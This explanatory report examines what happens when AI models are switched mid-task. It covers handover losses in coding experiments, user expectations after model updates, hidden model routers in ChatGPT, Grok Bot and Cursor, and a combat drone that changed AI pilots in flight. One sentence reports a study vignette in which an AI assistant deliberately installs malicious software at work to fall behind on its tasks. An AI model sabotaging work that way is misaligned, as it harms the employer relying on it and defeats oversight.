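Restating the goal after a switch takes little effort and may help. When the instructions stated explicitly that the fund must use its entire budget, including the stocks it already held, GPT-5-mini, which had been struggling, recovered fully. Most of the other models improved little or not at all.

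### When the model's name is right and the expectation is wrong

In a classic mode error, the person is wrong about which mode the machine is in. These experiments suggest that someone can know which AI model is active and still misjudge what it will do, because its behaviour also depends on the record of the work so far. The mode is, in effect, the combination of the model and that record.

In the earlier customs example, one model makes errors on 10% of forms and another on 2%. Halfway through a batch, the operator switches from the worse model to the better one, which continues in the same conversation. The operator sees the new name and checks one form in ten, as usual for that model. If the switch closes only 47% of the gap, as it did for the Claude models on coding, the error rate is 10 − 0.47 × 8, or about 6.2%, and the checks miss about 5.6 bad forms in every 100 instead of 1.8. The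 real figure for customs forms could be quite different. The operator has no reason to suspect a problem, because the better model is active.

If the better model performs poorly after the switch, the operator may also wrongly conclude that it is bad at customs forms and stop using it, when a new conversation would have solved the problem. People's expectations of a model also depend on their experience with the previous one, an effect that none of these experiments could measure.

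Telling the receiving model about the switch makes little difference. When Ganz and colleagues added a message telling Opus that a different model had done the earlier work, the share of tasks solved rose from 69.3% to 70.5%, and the cost rose by five cents.

In real work, a programmer might get better results than these figures suggest by noticing that Opus was following one of Haiku's wrong guesses and telling it to stop. They might also make things worse by switching again. The scoring was automatic, so it couldn't measure everything a user would care about, such as whether a bug fix that passes its tests is easy to maintain. The tasks were mostly coding and short conversations, with smaller tests of shopping, planning and web search, so the results may not apply to something like a long legal negotiation.

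Some designers make the switch harder to see. *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses* (2026) describes a tiny model that starts a reply immediately and a larger model that finishes it, sometimes from the middle of a sentence. The larger model is instructed to make the two parts read as one. The user gets a faster answer, but someone who later finds a mistake can't tell from the text which model made it.

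A log can preserve that information without interrupting the user. Khraishi and colleagues recommend recording which model wrote each turn and monitoring the first replies after a switch especially closely. Before replacing a model, a company can have the new one continue old conversations and compare its replies with those it gives when it has written the whole conversation itself, which would reveal a bad pairing before it affects customers.

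## What people expect of an AI after it has changed

People who switch AI models carry over expectations from the previous one about how often it errs, which tasks it gets wrong, and how to word requests. Those expectations can cause errors even if the new model is better. Researchers first studied this problem with updates, in which a developer replaces one version of an AI with another without giving the user a choice.

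### A more accurate AI and a worse team

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will be readmitted to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns to trust its predictions for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting its predictions for those patients.

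To test the effect, the researchers paid online workers to play a game in which they judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting Marvin's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so a worker who accepted every answer would break even on average. Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as getting every blue square wrong, and workers could make money only by working out the rule from feedback.

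Halfway through the 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose to 85%. For one group of workers, its errors now followed a narrower version of the old rule, such as failing only on small blue squares, so it made no new kinds of error. These workers did better after the update. For another group, Marvin began to fail on objects it used to get right, and these workers did worse than those whose Marvin had never improved.

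The payoffs show how this can happen. A worker who has learned the old rule perfectly accepts 80 right answers in every 100 and earns $3.20. Suppose that after the update, all of Marvin's errors fall on objects for which this worker trusts it. Out of habit, the worker would accept 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and earn $2.60 − $2.40 = $0.20. Learning the new rule perfectly would raise that to $3.40. So the update could eventually add 20 cents per 100 objects, but it could cost the worker $3.00 per 100 until they noticed the change.

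The workers did adjust, and their results stabilised again. But adjusting was easy in the game because feedback was immediate and one short rule covered every error. No such rule describes a language model's errors, so its users would probably take longer to adjust. They may have learned less about the old model's errors, though, so they would have less to unlearn.

### Measuring compatibility

Bansal and colleagues call an update compatible with a user's expectations if the new version is still right wherever the old version was right and the user trusted it. Developers usually don't know what each user trusts, so the researchers also propose a score that ignores trust:

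compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right).

A score of 1 means that the new version introduces no new errors, but a score close to 1 doesn't guarantee that users can safely rely on their old habits. In the hospital example, suppose the new version makes two errors per 100 patients, both among the 95 whom the old version got right. The score is 93 ÷ 95, or about 0.98, but both errors could be in predictions for elderly patients, which the doctor no longer questions.

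The researchers also trained simple prediction programs on real data about repeat offending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital. Training on 5,000 examples instead of 200 made every program more accurate, but the compatibility scores were only 0.40 to 0.76. These figures need some caution because the paper says the score is 0 when all of the new version's errors are new, which doesn't follow from its formula.

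Developers can train for compatibility. Training normally adjusts a program to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how wrong its predictions are. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

total loss = *L* + λ × *D*.

*L* is the usual loss, and *D* is the loss on only those examples that the old version got right. A larger λ penalizes new errors more heavily. In tests of this method, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tailored the method to different users, which improved the trade-off by amounts ranging from about 4% for some groups to about 60% for another.

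Someone who switches to another company's model can't count on such training, because that company has no particular reason to preserve the old model's successes. But they can estimate compatibility by giving the new model some jobs that the old one did well.

### Whether people notice the change

There seem to be few experiments in which people work with one AI and then another. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in portraits from the American Civil War. For each person's eight searches, software chose at random between two Microsoft face recognition models, one from 2017 and one from 2021. Participants weren't told which. After every search but the first, they said whether they thought the model had changed since the previous search.

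Participants correctly judged whether the model had changed 48.9% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They said it had changed in 57% of the cases where it had, and in 62% of the cases where it hadn't. Yet the older model returned an average of 378 possible matches and the newer one 20, and participants could see the number of results for both searches when they answered. Some confusion was reasonable, because the portrait usually changed too, which could also explain different results.

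Participants still rated the newer model as more accurate, at 34 compared with 18 for the older one on a scale from −100 to 100. So they could tell that some results were better than others, but not which model had produced them. People who can't tell which model produced a result can't learn what to expect from each one.

Suspecting a switch didn't make people much more careful either. Those who thought the model had changed scrolled through about two more results, but they didn't make more side-by-side comparisons or spend more time on the search.

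People identified 63% of the true matches in their search results with the newer model and 56% with the older one. Mohanty and colleagues call this a minimal improvement. But their measure excludes matches the search missed, and the newer model missed fewer, so people probably found noticeably more matches overall. They were no better at rejecting wrong faces with the newer model.

### Carrying beliefs from one task to the next

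People also carry expectations from one task to another when the AI stays the same. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 US adults used one simulated assistant for three different tasks. The assistant's scripted answers were right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning travel and 90% when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order. In each round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

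A person who ended one task with a belief 10 points higher started the next with a belief about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat this as irrational, because the tasks were unrelated and the user should have started afresh. That seems too strict, since a person who knows little about an assistant can reasonably take its performance on one task as weak evidence about another. The carry-over becomes a problem when it persists after the person has better evidence.

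The experiment suggests that it might, because people revised their beliefs slowly. The researchers compared them with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. In their version,

new belief = (*S* × *p* + *c*) ÷ (*S* + *n*),

where *p* is the starting belief, *c* is the number of right answers out of *n*, and *S* is the number of earlier answers that the starting belief is worth. Suppose someone expects 70% accuracy, holds that belief as firmly as if they had seen ten answers, and then sees three right answers out of ten. Bayes' rule gives (7 + 3) ÷ 20, or 50%. Participants' revisions were about half the size that the rule prescribed, and at that rate this person would still expect about 60%, twice the accuracy they had just seen.

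Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67% of the reported beliefs didn't change from one round to the next. When people did change their number, the changes were on average close to what Bayes' rule prescribed. They were more likely to change it after a more surprising result. People who repeated a number may not have changed their minds, but they may also have been rounding, or tired from having to give a number 30 times. If the unchanged reports do reflect real beliefs, someone whose new model is slightly worse may ignore several small signs of it and then abruptly lose trust after one glaring error.

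People who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often, and people who were more confident in themselves let it answer less often.

An earlier experiment, *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), found that five answers with misleading levels of confidence were enough to affect trust over the long term. When the AI was confidently wrong about only one kind of question, either maths or trivia, people trusted it differently on the two kinds. So people can keep tasks partly separate, which fits the Delft finding that only about a third of a difference in belief carried over.

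### Trusting too much and too little

After a switch, people can trust a new model too much because the last one was good, or too little because the last one was bad. Research on updates gives some evidence of the first error. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust after an update made the AI worse. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) argues, rather than shows by experiment, that people may also overtrust a new version because they assume the latest must be the best.

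The most direct evidence for the second error comes from Richardson and colleagues, whose work Biswas and colleagues summarise. People used several algorithms for prediction tasks, and when one performed badly, they became less willing to use unrelated ones. Longoni and colleagues found something similar in 13 experiments with over 3,000 people, using written scenarios about government welfare programmes. An AI's mistake lowered people's opinion of other AIs more than a human official's mistake lowered their opinion of other officials.

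People also extend their moral judgments of one AI to other AIs. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024) had people read about an assistant that deliberately installed malicious software at work so that it could fall behind on its tasks. Readers thought worse of AIs in general when the assistant was an AI, but they didn't think worse of humans in general when the assistant was human. Participants only gave opinions about an imaginary event, so the study doesn't show whether anyone would have stopped using another AI.

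Distrust may be harder to correct than overtrust. In the Delft experiment, people saw whether the AI was right even when they chose to answer for themselves, so they could discover that they were too suspicious. Outside the laboratory, someone who stops using a model because they distrust it no longer sees its answers. Someone who trusts a model too much keeps using it, and may eventually see an error too obvious to miss.

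### How people divide work among several assistants

Many people now knowingly choose among AI models. Most of the evidence about these people is self-reported, so it may not match what they actually do.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 US users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only 43% used different main assistants for different kinds of task. The choice often varied with the task. For example, Anthropic's Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users overall but for 33% of those who used AI for coding. Someone who codes with Claude and looks up facts with ChatGPT may still finish each task with the assistant they started it with, so these figures don't necessarily show switching in the middle of a task.

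The survey also suggests that people trust some AI assistants more than others. Among people who knew of Claude but didn't use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. Zou, who works at the company Profound, concludes that people come to trust Claude by using it, but acknowledges that people who already trusted it may have been more likely to start using it. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

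Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report more use of several assistants, with 82% of 170 active users using two or more. But they recruited mainly through online technology forums, which attract enthusiasts, and counted any use in the past six months. People whose first AI tool was ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher, on a five-point scale, than people who came to it from a competitor. Awan and colleagues attribute this to habit, though people who change tools may also be harder to please.

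They also describe switching as taking negligible effort. *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports otherwise, based on four-day diaries and interviews with ten people in South Korea who regularly used several assistants. Those who changed assistants partway through a job, for example from ChatGPT for ideas to Claude for polishing, had to explain their goals and limits again. Four participants sometimes stayed with a familiar assistant because explaining everything to another did not seem worth the effort. The two accounts are compatible, since opening another assistant is easy but moving unfinished work to it is harder.

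People's prompting habits also kept them from switching assistants. Three of the ten participants sometimes blamed a poor answer on their prompt and rewrote the prompt instead of trying another assistant. That is often sensible, but it can also keep people from noticing a model's weaknesses. One participant still trusted Claude for writing because of a first impression that its style was calm and clear, while ChatGPT's was showy.

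Four participants checked important answers with a second assistant. One would paste Claude's answer into ChatGPT and ask what it thought, hoping to start a debate. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the second model has already seen the first one's answer. Asking the second model the original question in a new conversation would be a better check, though both models could still make the same error.

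### Labels, track records and practice

Mohanty and colleagues also tested what happens when people know which model they are using. For two weeks, ten regular users of a website for identifying Civil War photos could switch between the same two face recognition models, labelled "old" and "new". They preferred the new model for 54 photos, the old one for 27 and both for 19.

The labels didn't give participants a shared or accurate idea of how the models differed. Some thought the new model was better at matching eyes and ears, while another thought the old one took in a wider range of features. Some thought the old model was slower, though both took the same time. One concluded that the new model could read words on the photos. The study didn't measure whether the labels helped anyone identify more people correctly.

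*Assessing Policy Updates* cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that even a simple notice of a model change can help repair trust after a failure. But a notice alone gives no evidence that the new model deserves that trust.

A track record could provide such evidence. Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users how many of the AI's answers in a session were correct, and how few examples the users' impression of the AI rests on, but they didn't test the idea. Their results suggest the record should be specific to the task, since a single overall score would encourage people to carry expectations from one kind of work to another.

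Practice helped when people could see the results. The workers in the assembly-line game relearned where Marvin failed because they saw after every round whether it had been right. The people searching for faces got no better at spotting a change of model over their seven comparisons. Feedback is a likely reason for the contrast, though the tasks differed too much to prove it. Someone who has just switched models can get feedback by starting with a few jobs whose answers they already know. A good set includes some that the old model got right, to test whether the new one deserves the same trust, and some that it got wrong, in case the new one can do them.

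## Chatbots that choose the model for the user

Trying a new model on familiar jobs only works if the user knows the model has changed. Many AI products now have a router that picks the model, and some never show the user which one it picked. Autopilots also change modes without a command from the pilot, but they display the new mode.

### The GPT-5 launch

Until August 2025, ChatGPT users chose from a menu of models such as o3, GPT-4.5 and o4-mini-high. OpenAI then replaced most of the menu with GPT-5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower model that reasons before answering harder ones, and a router that chooses between them. OpenAI said users would no longer have to work out which model was right for a task.

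According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chooses a model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether it needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on usage data, including when users switch models themselves, which responses they prefer and how often the answers are correct.

The programmer Willison (2025) noted that ChatGPT dropped at least eight older models with no transition period. When users reopened an old conversation, it continued in the nearest GPT-5 model. For example, GPT-4o chats moved to GPT-5, and o3 chats moved to GPT-5-Thinking. This changed the model for anyone in the middle of a task, and the new model had the old model's replies to build on.

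On 8 August, in an update that Willison reproduced, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been out of action for much of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". A user who got a poor answer that day couldn't tell whether GPT-5 was a weak model, the router had misjudged the question, or the router wasn't working. It would have made sense to use another product in the first case, ask for more thinking in the second, and wait a day in the third.

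Some users also objected that ChatGPT was sending them to cheaper, less capable models than they were used to, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Others missed the personality of GPT-4o or o3. Some of the disappointment probably had little to do with the router, since OpenAI's leaders had spent a long time raising expectations, as Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) points out.

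Within a day of the launch, Altman promised to let ChatGPT Plus subscribers use GPT-4o again. He also said OpenAI would adjust how the router chose models, make it easier to select the reasoning model manually, and show more clearly which model was answering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* adds that the company wanted more data before deciding how long to keep the old models.

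### Sensitive conversations

In *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models. This was part of a 120-day plan to respond better to people in distress.

Later that month, users who had chosen GPT-4o reacted strongly to some of its replies. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a post that Willison quoted that OpenAI was testing a safety router. If a conversation touched on a sensitive or emotional topic, ChatGPT could switch temporarily to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such topics. The router handled each message separately, and ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked.

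The Decoder points out that OpenAI had first presented the feature as a safeguard for "acute distress". Turley's post, however, covered emotional topics in general. The public therefore knew that some routing was coming, but users learned of a particular switch during a conversation only if they asked. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* also warned that the model could change without the user noticing.

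When the software routes each message separately, asking the chatbot which model it is isn't a reliable way to find out which model wrote an earlier reply. "Which model are you?" is a new message on an unemotional topic, so the default model may answer it, even if another model wrote the reply that puzzled the user.

Switching quietly can be reasonable, because a notice in the middle of a conversation about suicide could make someone feel that the assistant had handed them off to someone else, or prompt them to reword the message to get the old model back. But a person who chose GPT-4o for its warmth may take a sudden change of tone as a judgment on what they just said. Some users accused OpenAI of treating adults like children, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system parental controls on ChatGPT*. A small label on the reply, which the user could open later, would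 inform them without interrupting the conversation.

*Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) lists this routing as one of several safety measures. Others included training the model to recognise distress, widening access to crisis hotlines and adding reminders to take breaks. Because OpenAI made so many changes at once, it is hard to know how much the routing helped.

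### OpenAI's products in late 2026

OpenAI still offers both routing and choice. *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (Sood, 2026) describes ChatGPT Dots as always-on agents that pick the model for each task and can use several models on one job. In November 2026, OpenAI added GPT-6 Astra and the faster GPT-6.1 Terra to the models Dots can use. Terra also helps OpenAI offer Dots to more people, so the need to save computing power may influence which model a user gets.

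Users still have choices to make in other parts of ChatGPT. *Which ChatGPT model should you use in 2026?* (Vargas, 2024), a guide that Digital Trends updated in August 2026, compares the options. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* covers conversation settings and speed options in Work, a part of ChatGPT.

Dividing the app into Chat and Work can itself cause a mode error. TechRadar's *GPT-6 just exposed something confusing about ChatGPT* explains that people couldn't use GPT-6 in Chat when it first came to ChatGPT. Someone who had read that ChatGPT now had GPT-6 could type a question into Chat and judge the new model by an older one's answer. *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT* (Moon, 2026) reported on 8 October 2026 that OpenAI was making the model available on every plan.

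### Grok Bot and its competitors' models

On 7 October 2026, Elon Musk announced that Grok Bot, SpaceX's AI agent app, would start using outside models alongside the company's own: Claude Opus 5.5 from its competitor Anthropic, Midjourney for images and Suno for music. The app would use "whatever is most likely to give you the best outcome". Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, notes that Musk did not explain which tasks would go to which outside model.

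Three days later, the product's documents were inconsistent about whether users could find out which model had answered. The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), an audit by a machine-run news site, found a help page stating that Grok Bot didn't show the model and a security page stating that usage records showed it.

By mid-November, the documents agreed that users couldn't find out. According to xAI's *Frequently asked questions*, updated on 12 November, Grok Bot has no model menu and doesn't show which model handled a request. The usage records don't name the model either, and it can change from one request to the next. (xAI is Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX.)

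Employers have little more control. Grok Bot runs on accounts from Cursor, a coding tool that lets a company list the models its staff may use. xAI first warned customers that Grok Bot might not follow the company's list, and the later *Grok Bot security FAQ* says the list doesn't apply. xAI uses outside models only from a published list of suppliers, but *Grok Bot security* doesn't guarantee a fixed set of models. A company whose contracts restrict who may process its data has to raise this with its account manager.

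The one exception is that users can specify the model for a separate coding agent that Grok Bot can start in their Cursor account, according to a reply to HarryMunro in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*.

Hidden switches matter more here than in a chatbot that only writes text, because Grok Bot can run commands, use websites and send messages. All of a user's Bots share one cloud computer and the same files and logins. When an action needs approval, the user can click "Always allow", which can save a rule for similar actions. They might do this after watching one model handle the action well, but the rule could later apply to another model. The user can't limit the rule to the model they watched, because they don't know which one it was.

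Some safeguards work whichever model is active. A separate review model examines risky actions before they run, and can block them or ask the user for approval. Large customers can also have their own software inspect each request before it reaches a model. These checks can prevent harm, but they don't help someone work out why one report was worse than the last.

### Finding out which model answered

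Cursor's coding tool lets users choose a model from a menu or leave the choice to a router called Auto. Users can set the router to favour low cost, intelligence or a balance of the two, according to Cursor's *Available models*. The company doesn't disclose which models Auto uses, and according to a reply in the forum thread *Which Models used in Auto mode?*, users can't block particular ones. Auto's choice also depends on current demand, so the same request may go to different models at busy and quiet times.

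Even people who choose a model from the menu may not see its name afterward. In *Grok 4.5 not shown in agent window model selector when set*, a user reports that the tool displayed "Opus 5 High" after they picked Opus 5, but only "High Fast" after they picked Grok 4.5. A reply suggested this was intentional.

Users often can't find out which model they are using by asking it. One user of Google's Antigravity, another coding tool, had selected Claude Opus 4.5, but the model replied that it was unsure and might be Sonnet, a different Claude model. In *How can we verify which model Antigravity actually used*, this user asked whether the tool ever switched models without notice, for example when a quota ran out.

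A wrong name in a model's answer doesn't prove that a switch took place. Another user, ihssmaheel, reported a similar mismatch in *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*. The reply explained that a model often gets its own name wrong unless the software's instructions include it. The person replying had asked Antigravity the same question, and it answered "I'm Antigravity." A reliable label therefore has to come from the software that sent the request.

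Usage limits can also trigger a switch. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over once a user reached the limit. Because this switch depends on prior usage, it tends to come partway through long jobs. Someone translating a 40-page manual might get 30 pages from the full model and 10 from the smaller one. If clearly notified of the switch, they could wait for the limit to reset or check the last 10 pages more carefully.

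### The case for routers and the case for menus

A router saves people from learning the difference between o4-mini and o4-mini-high. Deciding takes attention, as it did for the students with the space bar, and most questions to a chatbot don't justify the effort. Routers can also reduce costs by sending easy questions to a cheaper model, and can use a specialist model the user has never heard of. A router's choice may also be based on better evidence than the user's, because OpenAI trains its router on the results of many people's conversations, while each user sees only their own.

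Letting users choose the model from a menu makes the system more predictable, because someone who always uses the same model can learn where it tends to fail. With a hidden router, users see a mixture of several models' errors, and the mixture can change whenever the company adjusts the router.

Knowing which model produced a result also makes it easier to hold someone responsible for it. If a law firm finds a wrong date in a contract that an AI drafted, and knows which model wrote the clause, it can check that model's other contracts and complain to the right company. A router could record its choices in a log, so choosing the model automatically doesn't have to hide this information.

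A router makes results harder to repeat. A researcher might use a chatbot to sort 1,000 survey answers into categories, half in May and half in June. If the router used different models in the two months, a shift in the results might be due to the models rather than the people surveyed. The researcher could detect the change from a log of which models were used, but would need a fixed model to prevent it.

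The company running the router may also have different priorities from the user. It pays for the computing, so it gains when a cheaper model gives an acceptable answer. Users can benefit too if this brings lower prices or higher limits, but they can't judge the trade-off if they can't see it. Cursor's settings for cost and intelligence at least let users state their preference.

Letting users choose a model from a menu can also improve the router. OpenAI's router learns partly from users switching models by hand, which shows where they disagreed with its choice.

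### When choosing pays

An invented example shows how good a chooser has to be. An office has two kinds of task, equally common, and two models. The first model is right 90% of the time on letters and 70% on spreadsheets, and the second is the reverse. An office that uses either model for everything scores

½ × 90 + ½ × 70 = 80%.

Now suppose that someone chooses a model for each task and picks the better one with probability *p*. The score is

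90*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 + 20*p* percent.

This exceeds 80% when *p* is above 0.5, so a chooser only slightly better than a coin toss improves the result. But switching can have drawbacks, such as time spent explaining the task again or the losses measured when one language model takes over another's work. If these drawbacks are equivalent to losing 4 points per task, the score falls to 66 + 20*p*, and choosing helps only when *p* is above 0.7.

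| Tasks sent to the better model | Score if switching is free | Score if switching costs 4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 76% |
| 60% | 82% | 78% |
| 70% | 84% | 80% |
| 80% | 86% | 82% |
| 100% | 90% | 86% |

The same calculation applies whether a person or a router picks the model. If switching loses 4 points, an employee who picks correctly 65% of the time should stick to one model, but a router that picks correctly 80% of the time is worth using.

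More generally, if each model's two scores are *d* points apart and switching costs *c* points, choosing pays when

*p* > ½ + *c* ÷ *d*.

With a penalty of 4 points, switching is a loss even for a perfect chooser if the difference is less than 8 points. The penalty may be lower if it applies only when the model changes. If letters and spreadsheets arrive in random order, the chooser changes models on about half the tasks, so the average penalty is 2 points and the break-even probability drops to 0.6.

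The mix of tasks also matters. If 80% of the office's tasks are letters, the first model alone scores 86%, and a chooser has to be right more than 80% of the time to beat it, even when switching has no downside. A router can therefore help someone whose tasks vary but get in the way of someone who mostly writes letters.

The example can also quantify the benefit of showing the model's name. Suppose a router picks the better model for 80 of 100 tasks, with no switching cost. The answers to those 80 tasks contain 8 errors on average, and the other 20 answers contain 6. An employee has time to check 20 answers, and a check always catches an error. If the router hides its choices, the employee checks 20 answers at random, catching 2.8 errors on average and missing 11.2. If the name is visible and the employee knows which model suits which task, they can check the 20 answers from the worse model,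 catching all 6 errors there and missing only the other 8.

The label alone doesn't give users that knowledge, as the users comparing the "old" and "new" face recognition models showed. But an employee who has it could send those 20 tasks to the other model instead of checking the mismatched answers. The other model would get 18 right on average instead of 14, and the employee could spend the time checking something else.

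## A combat drone that changed its AI pilot in flight

On 24 February 2026, the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet, flew a series of test tasks over the Mojave Desert under one company's AI, then repeated them under another company's AI before landing. The people running the flight had planned the switch, so it couldn't surprise them the way a hidden router can surprise a chatbot user. But the US Air Force wants fighter pilots to direct such drones from their cockpits. A pilot who is also flying a fighter may find it harder than an engineer on the ground to keep track of which AI is flying the drone.

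### One flight under two systems

The drone belongs to the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) programme. The Air Force plans to send CCAs out with crewed fighters for strikes, reconnaissance and jamming, with little direction from the pilots they accompany. Anduril and General Atomics each build their own design. The Air Force buys the aircraft separately from the mission autonomy, the software that decides how a drone carries out its orders. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit develops tactics for the drones, called this software "essentially the pilot in the seat".

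Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the Air Force's fighter purchases, disclosed at a conference that Anduril's YFQ-44A drone had switched AI pilots in flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*. Anduril's *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software* (2026) describes the sequence. The drone took off and flew itself to a chosen point, where Shield AI's program, Hivemind, took over and worked through its tasks. Anduril then switched the drone to its own program, Lattice, which completed the same tasks. Hivemind also had to handle changes to its mission during the flight, according to Shield AI's *Hivemind Completes First CCA Flight Test* (2026). Both companies reported success, but neither announcement included measurements of how well the software flew.

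It isn't clear who gave the command to switch. Anduril wrote that "Anduril" made the change and Helfrich said "we" did, but neither named a person or a console. The defence publisher Janes reports that the YFQ-44A flies itself while an operator monitors it, so someone on the ground probably sent the command, unless the team had written it into the flight plan. A fighter pilot almost certainly didn't send it, because Anduril listed work with crewed fighters among its future tests.

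### What the government standard separates

Two rival programs could fly the same drone because both follow the Autonomy-Government Reference Architecture, or A-GRA, a government-owned standard for connecting AI pilots to aircraft. It divides the drone's software into two parts, so an order passes through three steps:

1. A person gives the drone an order.
2. The mission autonomy works out how to carry it out and sends instructions to the aircraft.
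3. The flight autonomy, which comes with the aircraft, follows those instructions while keeping the aircraft flying safely.

Changing the AI pilot replaces the software in the second step but not the third. A supplier can therefore update its mission autonomy often without risking the aircraft's basic safety. If a new version picks a bad route, the flight software should still keep the drone from stalling. And if the flight software controls the engine, changing the AI pilot shouldn't be able to shut off the fuel, as changing consoles did on the Predator.

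The separation doesn't protect against faults in the flight software. General Atomics' YFQ-42A drone crashed on a test flight in April 2026. The company blamed an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026). Switching to another AI pilot would probably not have helped, because the new pilot would have relied on the same autopilot.

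The standard ensures that the aircraft will follow instructions from either AI pilot, but it doesn't make the two behave alike. They may send different instructions in response to the same order, so a drone can fly safely and still go somewhere the pilot who gave the order didn't want it.

The standard can also speed up changes to the pilot's display. Military Embedded Systems reports that replacing a human-machine interface once took four months, but took less than five hours in the laboratory under the standard. Pilots would still need time to learn a new display.

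### What the test didn't examine

The switch came after Hivemind had finished its set of tasks. Lattice started again from the beginning, so it didn't have to take over an unfinished task. In that respect, the flight was an easier test than the coding experiments in which one language model took over another's unfinished repair. In combat, the drone might be following an enemy aircraft when the switch came. The new system would need information about which aircraft it was following, which orders still applied, and what the pilot had forbidden.

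The published accounts of the flight also don't report what anyone in a cockpit knew about the active system, or how much work the switch caused them. The closest evidence on a fighter pilot's attention is the Army aviators' experiment, which involved no change of AI.

The test is better suited to comparing suppliers, because flying both programs on the same aircraft on the same day reduces the effect of differences in airframe and weather. But Lattice flew second, when the drone had burned some fuel and was lighter, so a fair comparison would also need flights in which Lattice went first.

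### A hypothetical case: the same order, carried out differently

In this invented case, a fighter pilot is circling over the sea with a drone alongside. The pilot orders the drone to identify a ship 56 nautical miles away. The drone flies at 480 knots, or 8 nautical miles per minute.

System A, the AI pilot, flies the drone 24 nautical miles toward the ship, photographs the ship from a distance of 32 nautical miles, and turns back. The round trip takes six minutes, three each way.

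Later in the flight, someone switches the drone to System B. The pilot gives the same order about another ship at the same distance. System B goes within 8 nautical miles to get a clearer picture, so the trip is 48 nautical miles each way and takes 12 minutes. After six minutes, when the pilot expects the drone back, it is at its farthest from the fighter and much closer to a ship that may be able to shoot it down.

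| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Closest distance to the ship | 32 nautical miles | 8 nautical miles |
| Time until the drone returns | 6 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Distance from the fighter after 6 minutes | 0 | 48 nautical miles |

Both systems followed the order and flew safely, so the flight software had nothing to correct. The pilot made a mode error. Showing the name "System B" in the cockpit would have prevented it only if the pilot knew how close System B usually flies.

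The pilot could add a limit to the order, such as "no closer than 30 miles". That would work under either system, but the pilot has to think of the right limit beforehand. Or the drone could show its planned route and return time before setting off. A pilot who saw "12 minutes" would know something was different without having to remember how either system behaves. Checking one route takes a moment, but checking several during a fight could take too long.

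### Learning how the systems differ

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight* reports Jensen's view that the standard sets a baseline but the systems are neither the same nor completely equal. Brigadier General David Epperson, commander of the US Air Force Warfare Center, said that as suppliers change their software, "we're going to understand better how those changes matter", referring both to the drones and to the pilots who direct them, including how to train those pilots. So the Air Force still had to find out how much retraining a change would require.

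Jensen's unit is supposed to find out by using the drones, starting with the basics, as an instructor would with a student pilot. Jensen also wants pilots to be able to ask a language model after a flight why the drone did what it did. That could teach a pilot that System B flies close to ships. The explanation would have to be based on the drone's records, because a language model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision. The explanation would also come too late for a pilot who needed the drone back after six minutes.

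### From one drone to several

In February, the Air Force wasn't considering Lattice for the first batch of drones, and Anduril was developing it with its own money. By June, Anduril was one of three companies funded to compete. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, the other two are Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, and three more companies remain in the pool of suppliers. The competition has two six-month phases. The first should end in mid-December 2026, and the Air Force plans to choose a primary supplier by summer 2027. DefenseScoop adds that the Air Force can still buy software from any of the six companies and plans to compare their products again after three years.

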